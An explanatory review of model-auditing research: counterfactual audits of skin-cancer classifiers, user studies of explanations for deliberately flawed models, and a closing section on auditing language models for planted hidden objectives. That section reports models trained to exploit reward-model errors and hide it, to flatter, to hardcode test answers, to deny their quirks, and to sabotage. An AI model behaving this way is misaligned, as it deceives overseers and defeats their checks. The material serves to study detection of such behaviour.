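In the technique that DeGrave and colleagues adapted, this second network compared each altered picture with real pictures that the classifier scored similarly. A generator could then do well by copying anything common in those pictures, whether or not the classifier used it. To prevent this, the researchers changed the network to compare altered pictures with real pictures of every kind.

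They tested the change with a planted feature, a red dot. They trained a classifier on images without the dot, so it was unlikely to rely on the dot. They then trained generators on images in which every melanoma had the dot in the corner. The old kind of generator altered the dot anyway, but the new kind left it alone.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. The dot is only partial evidence for this, because it is separate from the mole and easy to leave unchanged. Attributes that normally occur together, such as two colours in the same mole, are a harder test. The researchers also weakened the second condition until they could see the alterations clearly, so their judgement partly determined how much each picture changed.

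### Describing and counting the differences

The two dermatologists, Cai and Daneshjou, co-wrote the study and each had six years of experience. They first rejected pictures with visible flaws. The researchers then kept an original only if its altered versions passed for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs, which made 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so at that rate each dermatologist spent about 24 hours on the task.

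For each pair of pictures, a dermatologist said which looked more like melanoma, then listed the differences and which picture showed each one more prominently. The pairs came in random order, and the dermatologists did not know which classifier a pair belonged to or which picture it had labelled malignant. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers and dermatologists then grouped these descriptions into a list of standard terms, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" counted as the same attribute. For later pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the list or add a new term.

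An attribute's score for a classifier is the share of all assessments that recorded it as more prominent in, say, the malignant picture:

score = times recorded / (2 × number of pairs)

The researchers linked an attribute to malignant predictions if the dermatologists recorded it more than twice as often in the malignant picture as in the benign one, and to benign predictions if the reverse was true.

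The score doesn't show how much the two dermatologists agreed. An attribute scores 50% if both record it in the same half of the pairs, but also if one records it in every pair and the other never does. The preprint doesn't report how often they agreed about attributes.

It does report how well each dermatologist agreed with each classifier about which picture looked more malignant, using Cohen's kappa:

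κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A dermatologist choosing between two pictures would agree with the classifier about 50% of the time by chance, so agreeing on 80% of pairs would give a kappa of about 0.6. The dermatologists generally agreed well with the classifiers, except for ModelDerm. On dermoscopic images, which ModelDerm was not designed for, its kappa was negative, so the dermatologists agreed with it less often than they would have by chance.

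Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. A classifier whose judgements look sensible to an expert may therefore not be the most accurate.

### What moved the classifiers

Dermatologists recorded darker pigment in the mole more often than any other difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and they recorded it in most pairs. The table separates the attributes that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma from those that the researchers did not find used this way in the medical literature.

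| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Used by dermatologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the mole | More malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
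| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on photographs | No |
| Prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | No |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant on photographs | No |

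Redness is hard to place in either group because a pink rim around a mole has been linked to melanoma, but irritated harmless growths can also be red. The classifiers varied in how they responded to redness.

Some attributes ranked high for only one or two classifiers. Blurriness was among the ten most frequent attributes for SSCD, and cooler colours and a darker picture were among the ten most frequent for SIIM-ISIC on photographs.

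The five classifiers responded more consistently to changes in the mole than to changes in the skin around it. A pinker picture made DeepDerm's prediction more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, so no single prediction about the direction of pinkness's effect, based on dermatology alone, could have been right about both. A dermatologist who predicted that dark pigment matters would have been right about all five, but might have got the direction of its effect wrong for ModelDerm.

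### Checking one attribute directly

DeGrave and colleagues tested colour separately, because software can adjust an image's colour precisely without redrawing anything. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images, kept the lightness setting fixed, and recorded how each classifier's output changed.

As with the altered pairs, pinker images got more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma. The result also supports the dermatologists' view that "pinker skin" was often a change in the whole picture's colour balance. The lighting or the camera could cause such a change, which could alter the prediction for the same mole.

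The check also shows that an attribute's score does not measure how strongly a classifier relies on that attribute. The dermatologists recorded a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but shifting the colour had the largest effect on DeepDerm, whose average output fell by up to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attribute's score also depends on how many pictures it can apply to, whether the generator tends to change it, and how easily people notice it.

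The researchers present the colour test as validating the attributes in general, but it directly supports only one of them. They explain that existing tools cannot reliably add or remove most of the others, such as an irregular pigment network, without changing something else. To check separately for chance effects, they retrained one of Scanoma's generators and found that the key differences persisted in their examples.

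### What the method does and what the expert adds

The classifier's output guides what the generator changes in a picture, and the dermatologists name the change and judge whether it is medically relevant.

Naming what changes a classifier's output can take training. Online workers could describe a defendant as scruffy, but someone without medical training would probably not recognise a blue-white veil or know that it can be a sign of melanoma. The three kinds of heat map the researchers tried, including Grad-CAM, gave the dermatologists much less to describe, showing only that the classifier might be using the mole.

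Interpreting a classifier's mistakes also requires medical knowledge. Scanoma misclassified one benign mole as malignant, partly because of its dark pigment and irregular network. The dermatologists on the team found the same features worrying and would have taken a biopsy. Scanoma also misclassified a benign growth as malignant, partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves, which the dermatologists thought was probably irrelevant. ModelDerm missed a melanoma but recognised an altered version with lighter pigment, more redness and less hair. Dermatologists would not normally take lighter pigment as a sign of melanoma.

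Experts can struggle to say whether a feature is relevant, even after they have named it. Daneshjou, quoted by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI, described one classifier's association between hairiness and melanoma as incorrect. But according to the preprint, hair may indicate where on the body a mole is, just as brown spots may indicate age or sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. These features could have some predictive value even though no diagnostic guideline includes them. A developer would still have to decide whether a classifier should use them.

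### Where the audit depends on judgement

The dermatologists could record only differences that they noticed and had words for. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle change might have a large effect on a prediction, and that people could miss patterns peculiar to a classifier because of how they are used to seeing. Dermatologists have learned to look for dark pigment and multiple colours, and these had just been asked which picture looked more like melanoma. They may therefore have noticed familiar signs more readily than unfamiliar ones, which would make the classifiers seem more like dermatologists than they are. However, they also recorded many differences in the surrounding skin, so they did not look only for familiar signs.

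The audit does not estimate how much of each classifier's output the named attributes explain. Researchers could estimate this by having dermatologists rate unaltered pictures for each attribute and comparing the ratings with the classifier's predictions, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with grooming. If the ratings explained little, the classifier would probably be relying on something nobody had named or on combinations the ratings missed.

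The audit can also miss rare features. Neither rulers nor ink marks are among the ten most frequent attributes for any of the classifiers, but the classifiers may still use them. If only three of 100 original images contained a ruler and the generator never added one, at most 3% of pairs could differ in whether they showed a ruler, however strongly it affected the prediction.

The choice of terms also affects the counts. "Patchiness" and "uneven pigmentation" could describe similar moles, and using both terms for one difference would split its score between them. The standard list made the wording more consistent, but it came from the same two people whose descriptions it organised. Repeating the naming with a second pair of dermatologists, starting without the list, would show how much the results depend on who does it.

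The most serious uncertainty comes from attributes that change together. The dermatologists often saw darker surrounding skin in the images that a classifier called malignant, especially for SIIM-ISIC, which had been trained only on images of light skin. The classifier might respond to skin tone, dim lighting or camera settings, but the generator may have mixed these together, and the researchers say they cannot tell them apart from their image pairs. Each would be a concern for patients with dark skin, because many cameras are designed to reproduce light skin accurately. Attributing the darker surrounding skin to skin tone would require a separate test.

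Other generators can more obviously change several features at once. Rossi, Lopez and Comminiello (2024) report in *TACE* that one widely used method often alters the shape of a whole organ as well as the tumour.

### Similar work on other medical images

Researchers at Google developed a similar approach, which Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) describe in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. A panel of doctors and experts from other disciplines interprets the generated changes. The 2023 paper of the same title treats the results as hypotheses about which visual signals are correlated with the task, rather than claiming that every visible difference drives the classifier. These hypotheses can include signals that specialists do not yet know.

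More realistic images would remove some distractions for the people describing them. In a 2025 study of retinal scans, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell altered images from real ones.

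## People shown explanations of flawed models

The dermatologists who audited the skin-cancer classifiers each spent roughly a day studying images that researchers had made for the audit. A doctor or judge who uses a model is more likely to see a single prediction with an explanation beside it. That explanation can protect her from a flawed model only if it shows the feature that the model wrongly relies on, and she notices it, realises that the model shouldn't rely on it, and acts on that knowledge. Several teams have built flawed models on purpose to test whether explanations protect users in this way.

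### A bail model that used race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to advise judges on bail. All the students were at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. They objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students most wanted. It was 83% accurate at predicting which released defendants would flee or commit a new crime. The model was a list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some students directly. A program wrote three other lists of rules that imitated the model's predictions, to serve as explanations. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and said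 whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and court history included | Same prediction as the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

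Nearly all the students who could see race and gender in the rules rejected the model, while most of those who could not see them trusted it. Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance. The gap between these figures and the other two is much less likely to be due to chance. Most of the reasons the students gave also concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

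Rules without race can imitate a model that uses race if other features reveal it. In the extreme case, a prohibited feature and a permitted one always have the same value. The model uses the prohibited feature, the explanation uses the permitted one, and their predictions never differ. For less extreme cases, Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that some explanation without the prohibited features disagrees with the model in at most this share of cases:

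e + 2r + a

Here e is the disagreement between the model and the best explanation that may use any feature, and r is the disagreement between the model and the best substitute model that avoids the prohibited features. The third term, a, is the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of the substitute's explanation. r counts twice because the proof goes from the model to the substitute and back. If e and a are each 1% and r is 2%, an explanation that hides the prohibited features can still match the model in at least 94% of cases.

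The students applied their legal knowledge correctly to what they saw, but two of the explanations misrepresented the model. Agreement between an explanation's predictions and the model's, which Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity, does not show that both use the same features. Changing only the race recorded for each defendant and running the model again would have exposed the problem.

### Clinicians and a model that responded to age

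People may not notice that a model is flawed even when an explanation shows it using the wrong feature. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

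Each clinician diagnosed two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, that have no bearing on pneumonia.

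| Help from the model | Accuracy | Change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard predictions and heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions and heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased predictions by an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore gives no clear evidence that the maps helped, though they could have removed more than half of the harm. The Hospitalist reports that the unaided cases came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparisons with unaided accuracy. The order doesn't bias the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps, because both groups saw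 the cases in the same order.

The trial measured clinicians' diagnoses, not whether they noticed the bias. In one example from the University of Michigan, the heat map marked the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient without pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. They may have overlooked the marks or not known how to interpret them. A heat map that marks a bone does not show that the model is responding to the patient's age.

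Clinicians may also have good reason to ignore a strange heat map, because Grad-CAM often marked the wrong place on chest X-rays even when the network was accurate. Many of these clinicians were not looking for bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of them did not know a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

### What people relied on when judging dog classifiers

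In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

One classifier was sound, another had been trained on randomly labelled photographs, and a third had a final layer that the researchers had reset to random values. Participants also saw the sound classifier's predictions for breeds absent from its training data. They gave low ratings to the two faulty classifiers and to the sound one on unfamiliar breeds, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

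The researchers trained another classifier on photographs in which each breed always appeared against the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees, so it could use the background instead of the dog to identify the breed. The participants saw it tested on dogs with their usual backgrounds. Its predictions there were presumably often right, so the participants had to find the flaw by some means other than looking for wrong predictions. The table gives their average ratings.

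| Heat map | Sound classifier | Classifier trained on fixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two kinds of map, people rated the flawed classifier much lower than the sound one, and most said the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Some still recommended the flawed classifier. With Integrated Gradients, people did not rate the flawed classifier lower than the sound one. The effect of the maps is uncertain because every participant saw one, and some may have noticed the repeated backgrounds from the photographs alone.

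Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predictions to identify faulty classifiers. This works for dogs because many people can recognise a beagle. The researchers note that people might behave differently on tasks outside their expertise. Even expertise may not be enough. The clinicians in the respiratory trial were right only 73% of the time without help, so they could not easily tell when a prediction was wrong.

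### Looking for an unknown flaw

The fixed backgrounds were at least visible, and the researchers knew about them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether people can find a flaw that nobody has told them about. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and then checked that the network had come to rely on it:

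score = share of images that the network moves to the marked class when the planted feature is added

The calculation uses only images that the network did not already assign to that class. The researchers called a network flawed if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every planted feature and every class.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some participants learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on irrelevant features. The study compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition that showed only predictions. The first method, SmoothGrad, produced heat maps, and the second listed the training images that had most influenced a prediction. The third, TCAV, measures how strongly the network's score for a class responds to a concept that the user chooses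 and defines with example images, such as pictures with a hospital tag. The table shows the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
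| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people without a warning to reject the flawed classifier, and that with a warning only the concept test did. Even without a warning, though, explanations seem to have raised some doubt. People gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 when they saw a heat map or a concept test, while the sound classifier stayed at 4. A rating of 3 would still not keep a flawed model out of use. People who were warned but saw only predictions rated the flawed classifier higher than the sound one, so the warning alone did not help them tell the two apart.

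Someone who knows what to look for may also see it highlighted when the network does not use it, and could easily reject a sound network as a result. The researchers compared each heat map with an ideal map that marked only the hospital tag, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. On hand X-rays, plain gradients averaged 0.65 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 for networks that ignored it. On dog photographs, the averages were 0.71 and 0.76, so the heat maps were closer to the ideal map when the network ignored the tag.

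The opposite mistake is possible when the image has no tag. An engineer might check a network that uses a hospital tag to identify prepubertal children, but look only at X-rays without the tag. No heat map she sees can then mark it. She would have to suspect a problem from differences elsewhere in the map, without knowing what a sound network's map would look like. A blurred background was even harder to detect, because the explanations did not reliably reveal it even when the researchers knew it was there.

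### Confirmation bias, automation bias and anchoring

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, tested for it by measuring how explanations change the importance people attach to features. In one experiment, members of the public decided whether to invest with borrowers described by ten characteristics. They considered the same ten borrowers before and after a stage in which they received a model's predictions for 20 others. Some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw how the model had weighted each characteristic. In a second experiment, property experts estimated the listing prices of German apartments.

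People who saw explanations changed the weight they gave to features in the direction the explanations indicated. But their beliefs about which features matter changed unevenly. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias and warn that it can let misconceptions persist. If a flawed model relies on the wrong feature, a person who already believes that feature matters may take the explanation as support, and a person who doesn't may start to give it more weight.

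The law students' 88% trust in the third explanation does not necessarily show confirmation bias, even though that explanation included what they wanted and left out what they opposed. The explanation was plausible, and they had no evidence to check it against.

*Automation bias* means relying too much on a computer's output. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes it in clinicians who follow automated outputs even when these contradict what they can observe directly. The fall of 11.3 points with biased predictions fits this description, because the clinicians had the X-rays and test results and did better without the model. Some of the fall may reflect reasonable trust, since they had no reason to think the model was faulty. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* cites a similar result from psychiatry, where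 explanations did not protect users from deliberately poor recommendations about medication.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions, but only to 88.5% with the maps, an increase that was not statistically significant. Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or opinion one encounters, may have hidden some of the maps' value if the neurosurgeons had already settled on an answer. The maps may also have had nothing to add. Showing them before the predictions would help to distinguish these possibilities.

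Anchoring could also explain part of the harm in the respiratory trial. The clinicians estimated the likelihood of each diagnosis while they could see the model's estimate, and may have adjusted too little from it. Their accuracy alone does not distinguish anchoring from automation bias.

### What helped people to find a flaw

People have found flaws when the explanation named the feature in words they understood. Only one in ten law students trusted the bail model when the explanation listed race and gender. The pneumonia doctors recognised the asthma pattern from a readable rule, which also gave the direction of the effect. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many hospital variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. Such visits do help to predict death, but the model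 could misjudge patients if the pattern of religious visits changed.

Naming a feature is less useful when the reader cannot tell whether the model is wrong to use it. In the prescribing study, several participants said that the features listed in the explanations did not seem physiologically plausible. The explanations had no significant effect on how closely participants followed the model's advice. The list alone could not show whether the model was at fault, which is true of any implausible explanation.

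Letting people question the model about a feature they already suspect also helps. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other law students explore the bail model interactively, for example by asking how it made predictions for defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it, close to the 9.1% of students who trusted it after seeing the model itself. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and race is an obvious thing to ask about in a bail model. The concept test also requires someone to think of the feature, such as the hospital tag, before testing for it.

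Many well-known successes of explanation methods also involved features that researchers already knew about or suspected, as Adebayo and colleagues observe. In 2016, for example, LIME's developers used it to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Such demonstrations show that an explanation can confirm a suspicion, which is easier than discovering a flaw nobody suspected.

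Some studies report that people prefer one kind of explanation, but this is weak evidence that it would help them find flaws. In an experiment with 118 non-experts, described in the review of medical imaging, those who saw counterfactual images reported greater understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw LIME or another attribution method. Greater trust would have been undesirable if the model had been flawed.

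*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown flaws, contrary to the pessimistic conclusion. It evaluates explanation methods by comparing the explanations they produce for flawed and sound models. If these differ consistently, they contain information about the flaw, even if nobody has identified it. But a hospital that buys a single model usually has no sound version to compare it with, and a clinician would still have to recognise the difference and work out its cause.

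## Researchers searching a language model for a planted objective

The users in those studies looked at explanations chosen for them, whereas specialists investigating a model can choose their own tools and follow up on what they find. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which four teams of researchers investigated a chatbot that their colleagues had secretly trained to pursue an objective. The colleagues knew the objective, so they could grade the teams.

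A language model predicts the next word of a text, and a chatbot writes its replies by making these predictions one after another. Asking why a chatbot adds chocolate to an omelette recipe is therefore the same as asking what drives its predictions.

### The planted objective

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to score replies. The chatbot learns to write replies that score well, so if the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

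The researchers invented 52 such errors, one of which was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

A network does not always learn a pattern that researchers plant, as AttributionLab showed. The researchers therefore tested the model on the five errors they had left out of the second stage and on new errors they introduced during testing. The model exploited these errors too. The behaviours have nothing in common except the claim that reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores.

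In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Their model exploited the left-out errors when trained on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies, but not when trained only to imitate high-scoring ones. The documents alone were therefore not enough to produce the general objective.

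At first, Claude's answers readily revealed that it was aiming for high scores. The researchers then trained it not to reveal this, because otherwise the teams could have found this out just by asking.

### What the teams tried

The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team had no training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours, then had to explain its root cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to mention errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

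The teams chatted with the model and catalogued many odd replies. Asking the model about these replies helped little. When asked why it had suggested chocolate, for example, it might answer only that chocolate adds depth of flavour, which is plausible but not the real reason. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Auditors also wrote the opening of a reply for the model, worded as private notes on what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued with a note about not mentioning reward models.

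Three of the four teams correctly identified the planted objective. The decisive evidence for all three was a very small part of the training data that described errors in reward models. Once they had found it, they could read the list of errors there or ask the model what it knew about them. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. This one failure can't show how much the data mattered, because the teams may also have differed in skill, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing them.

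### Breaking internal activity into components

The best-performing team found the documents after one researcher worked for 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. Researchers usually call these components "features", but they are parts of the model's calculation, not inputs to it.

As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, h. The autoencoder approximates this list as a sum of fixed patterns:

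h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here dₖ is the pattern for component k, aₖ is how active that component is at this word, and b is a constant. In a common version, training chooses the patterns and activities that minimise

‖h − approximation‖² + λ · (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

over a large amount of text. The second term penalises activity, so only a few components are active at any one word. RuleFit discards most of its rules for a similar reason.

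For example, suppose h = (3, 1, 2), b is zero, and the patterns are d₁ = (1, 0, 1) and d₂ = (1, 1, 0). Then h = 2d₁ + d₂, so the activities are 2 and 1. To switch off the first component, a researcher subtracts 2d₁ and continues the model's calculation from the result, (1, 1, 0).

The training procedure doesn't name the components. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, describe three ways to interpret one: reading the texts that activate it most, finding the words whose internal representation is closest to its pattern, or having another language model write a description. Someone also has to choose which components to examine. Cywiński and colleagues ranked them by

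average activity on the chosen words × log(1 / share of all text on which the component is active)

With natural logarithms, a component scores about 1.4 if its average activity is 2 and it is active on half of all text. It scores about 6.9 if its average activity is 1 and it is active on only 0.1% of text. The formula favours rarely active components, but a person still has to choose the prompt and the words to measure.

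### How much rested on a guess

The winning team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the components that became active. One was most active on text about errors in reward models, which led the team to the documents.

Anthropic's researchers first thought the team had extracted knowledge the model was hiding. They then used the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to the query. The search found the crucial documents equally well without examining the model. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, which means much of the success came from the researchers' guess about what to look for. If the planted objective had been unrelated to AI, the same guess might have found nothing.

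Autoencoders did better when the researchers had only a symptom to start from. A search for documents similar to the omelette recipe returned other recipes. But the autoencoder components active while the model wrote the recipe included some for errors in reward models, as well as those for cooking. With autoencoders, the researchers didn't have to guess the subject before searching, although they still had to recognise its significance when they saw it.

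### Naming a component and testing the name

The replication on Llama shows how much a component's name can depend on who examines it. The researchers examined the 20 components most active at a particular point in the model's conversations. One became active when the model added a country's population in brackets, wrote unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. All these behaviours exploited the invented errors, and the component was also active on the documents describing those errors.

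In the original Llama, before the extra training, the same component was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and also on text about machine learning. Someone who read only those examples might reasonably have named it "technical writing". The researchers could recognise the pattern because they knew where the model was exploiting errors, but they were unsure whether the component would have helped an auditing team. Knowing the answer also put them at risk of confirmation bias. In the original experiment, the autoencoder had been trained partly on the planted documents, which may have made it easier to find a component with a clear meaning.

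Researchers can test a component's name by changing the component and observing the model. Anthropic's researchers switched the components for reward-model errors on and off, and found that these components caused the model to put chocolate in the omelette. This is much better evidence that the model relies on a component than a list of texts on which the component is active.

Even so, more than one name may fit the result. If switching off a component removes the chocolate, "errors in reward models" could be the right name, but so could "chocolate in savoury dishes". An analyst could distinguish them by switching the component off while the model recommends films or reports populations, where the reply should change only if the first name is right. She could also check that a chocolate cake recipe keeps its chocolate. Because any large disturbance might alter a reply, she could switch off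 unrelated components of similar strength for comparison. DeGrave and colleagues used random patches for the same purpose when they swapped the side markers on X-rays.

### Repeating the search with AI agents

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't play the game again once they know the answer. Language models that work as investigators can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one such agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Individual agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to success. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may not hold for other models.

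In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools on a wider range of planted behaviours. They trained 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some versions with example conversations and in others with documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, and the one that explicitly penalised confessions worked better.

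The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. Each run ended with up to ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right. With 16 runs per model, each single-condition row below covers 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
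| Writing the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the investigator has begun | 51.6% |
| Any of the three tools above, without a helper to write the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adjusting internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only the model's inputs and outputs. They worked well because a second language model wrote many varied prompts for them. Without that help, the investigator used the tools too little or badly. Sheshadri and colleagues think this help may matter less as agents become more capable.

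Tools that use internal activity helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Four of them averaged about 51%, but the fifth, the honesty adjustment, lowered the overall average. The five tools made little difference on models trained on example conversations with the same weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

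Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, which showed components related to AI governance. Two of the prompting tools each led to 15 successes.

A correct label may still not lead to the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed a directly relevant component, labelled as being about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigators then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

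The autoencoder's results may also reflect how its components were presented to the agent. The agent saw components that were active on 50 general prompts, whereas the winning human team chose its own prompts and could follow up on a suspicion.

Interpretability tools did somewhat better in other experiments. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Tools that read the models' internal activity generally helped a small language model guess the secret, but they were mostly no help when applied to the original models, before this training. Words read directly from the activity were more useful than written descriptions of components, whose value depended heavily on their quality. But starting a secret-keeping model's reply for it worked better still, with over 90% success on two of the three kinds of secret.

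A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes a model's internal activity in sentences from which the activity can be reconstructed. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers tested it on the original game. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data that had been so important to the human teams.

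These games mostly measure whether investigators find a flaw that exists. An investigator who suspects every model would do well on that measure, so Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, which made them easier to catch.

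### Behaviours that nobody planted

An objective that arises during ordinary training may be harder to find than a planted one, because it may not have a small set of documents that explains it and may affect the model's internal activity more diffusely. The way an objective is planted can also easily favour a tool. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations. This biased the models' internal activity towards the secret and made the interpretability tools look unrealistically effective.

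A planted objective can also be harder to find than one that arises by accident, because researchers train the model to conceal it, while an accidental objective might show up in ordinary conversation. Across the tools in AuditBench, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a real flaw. The answer key may also be incomplete, since Llama had quirks before the researchers planted anything. An investigator who reported one of those quirks would have found a real problem but received no credit.

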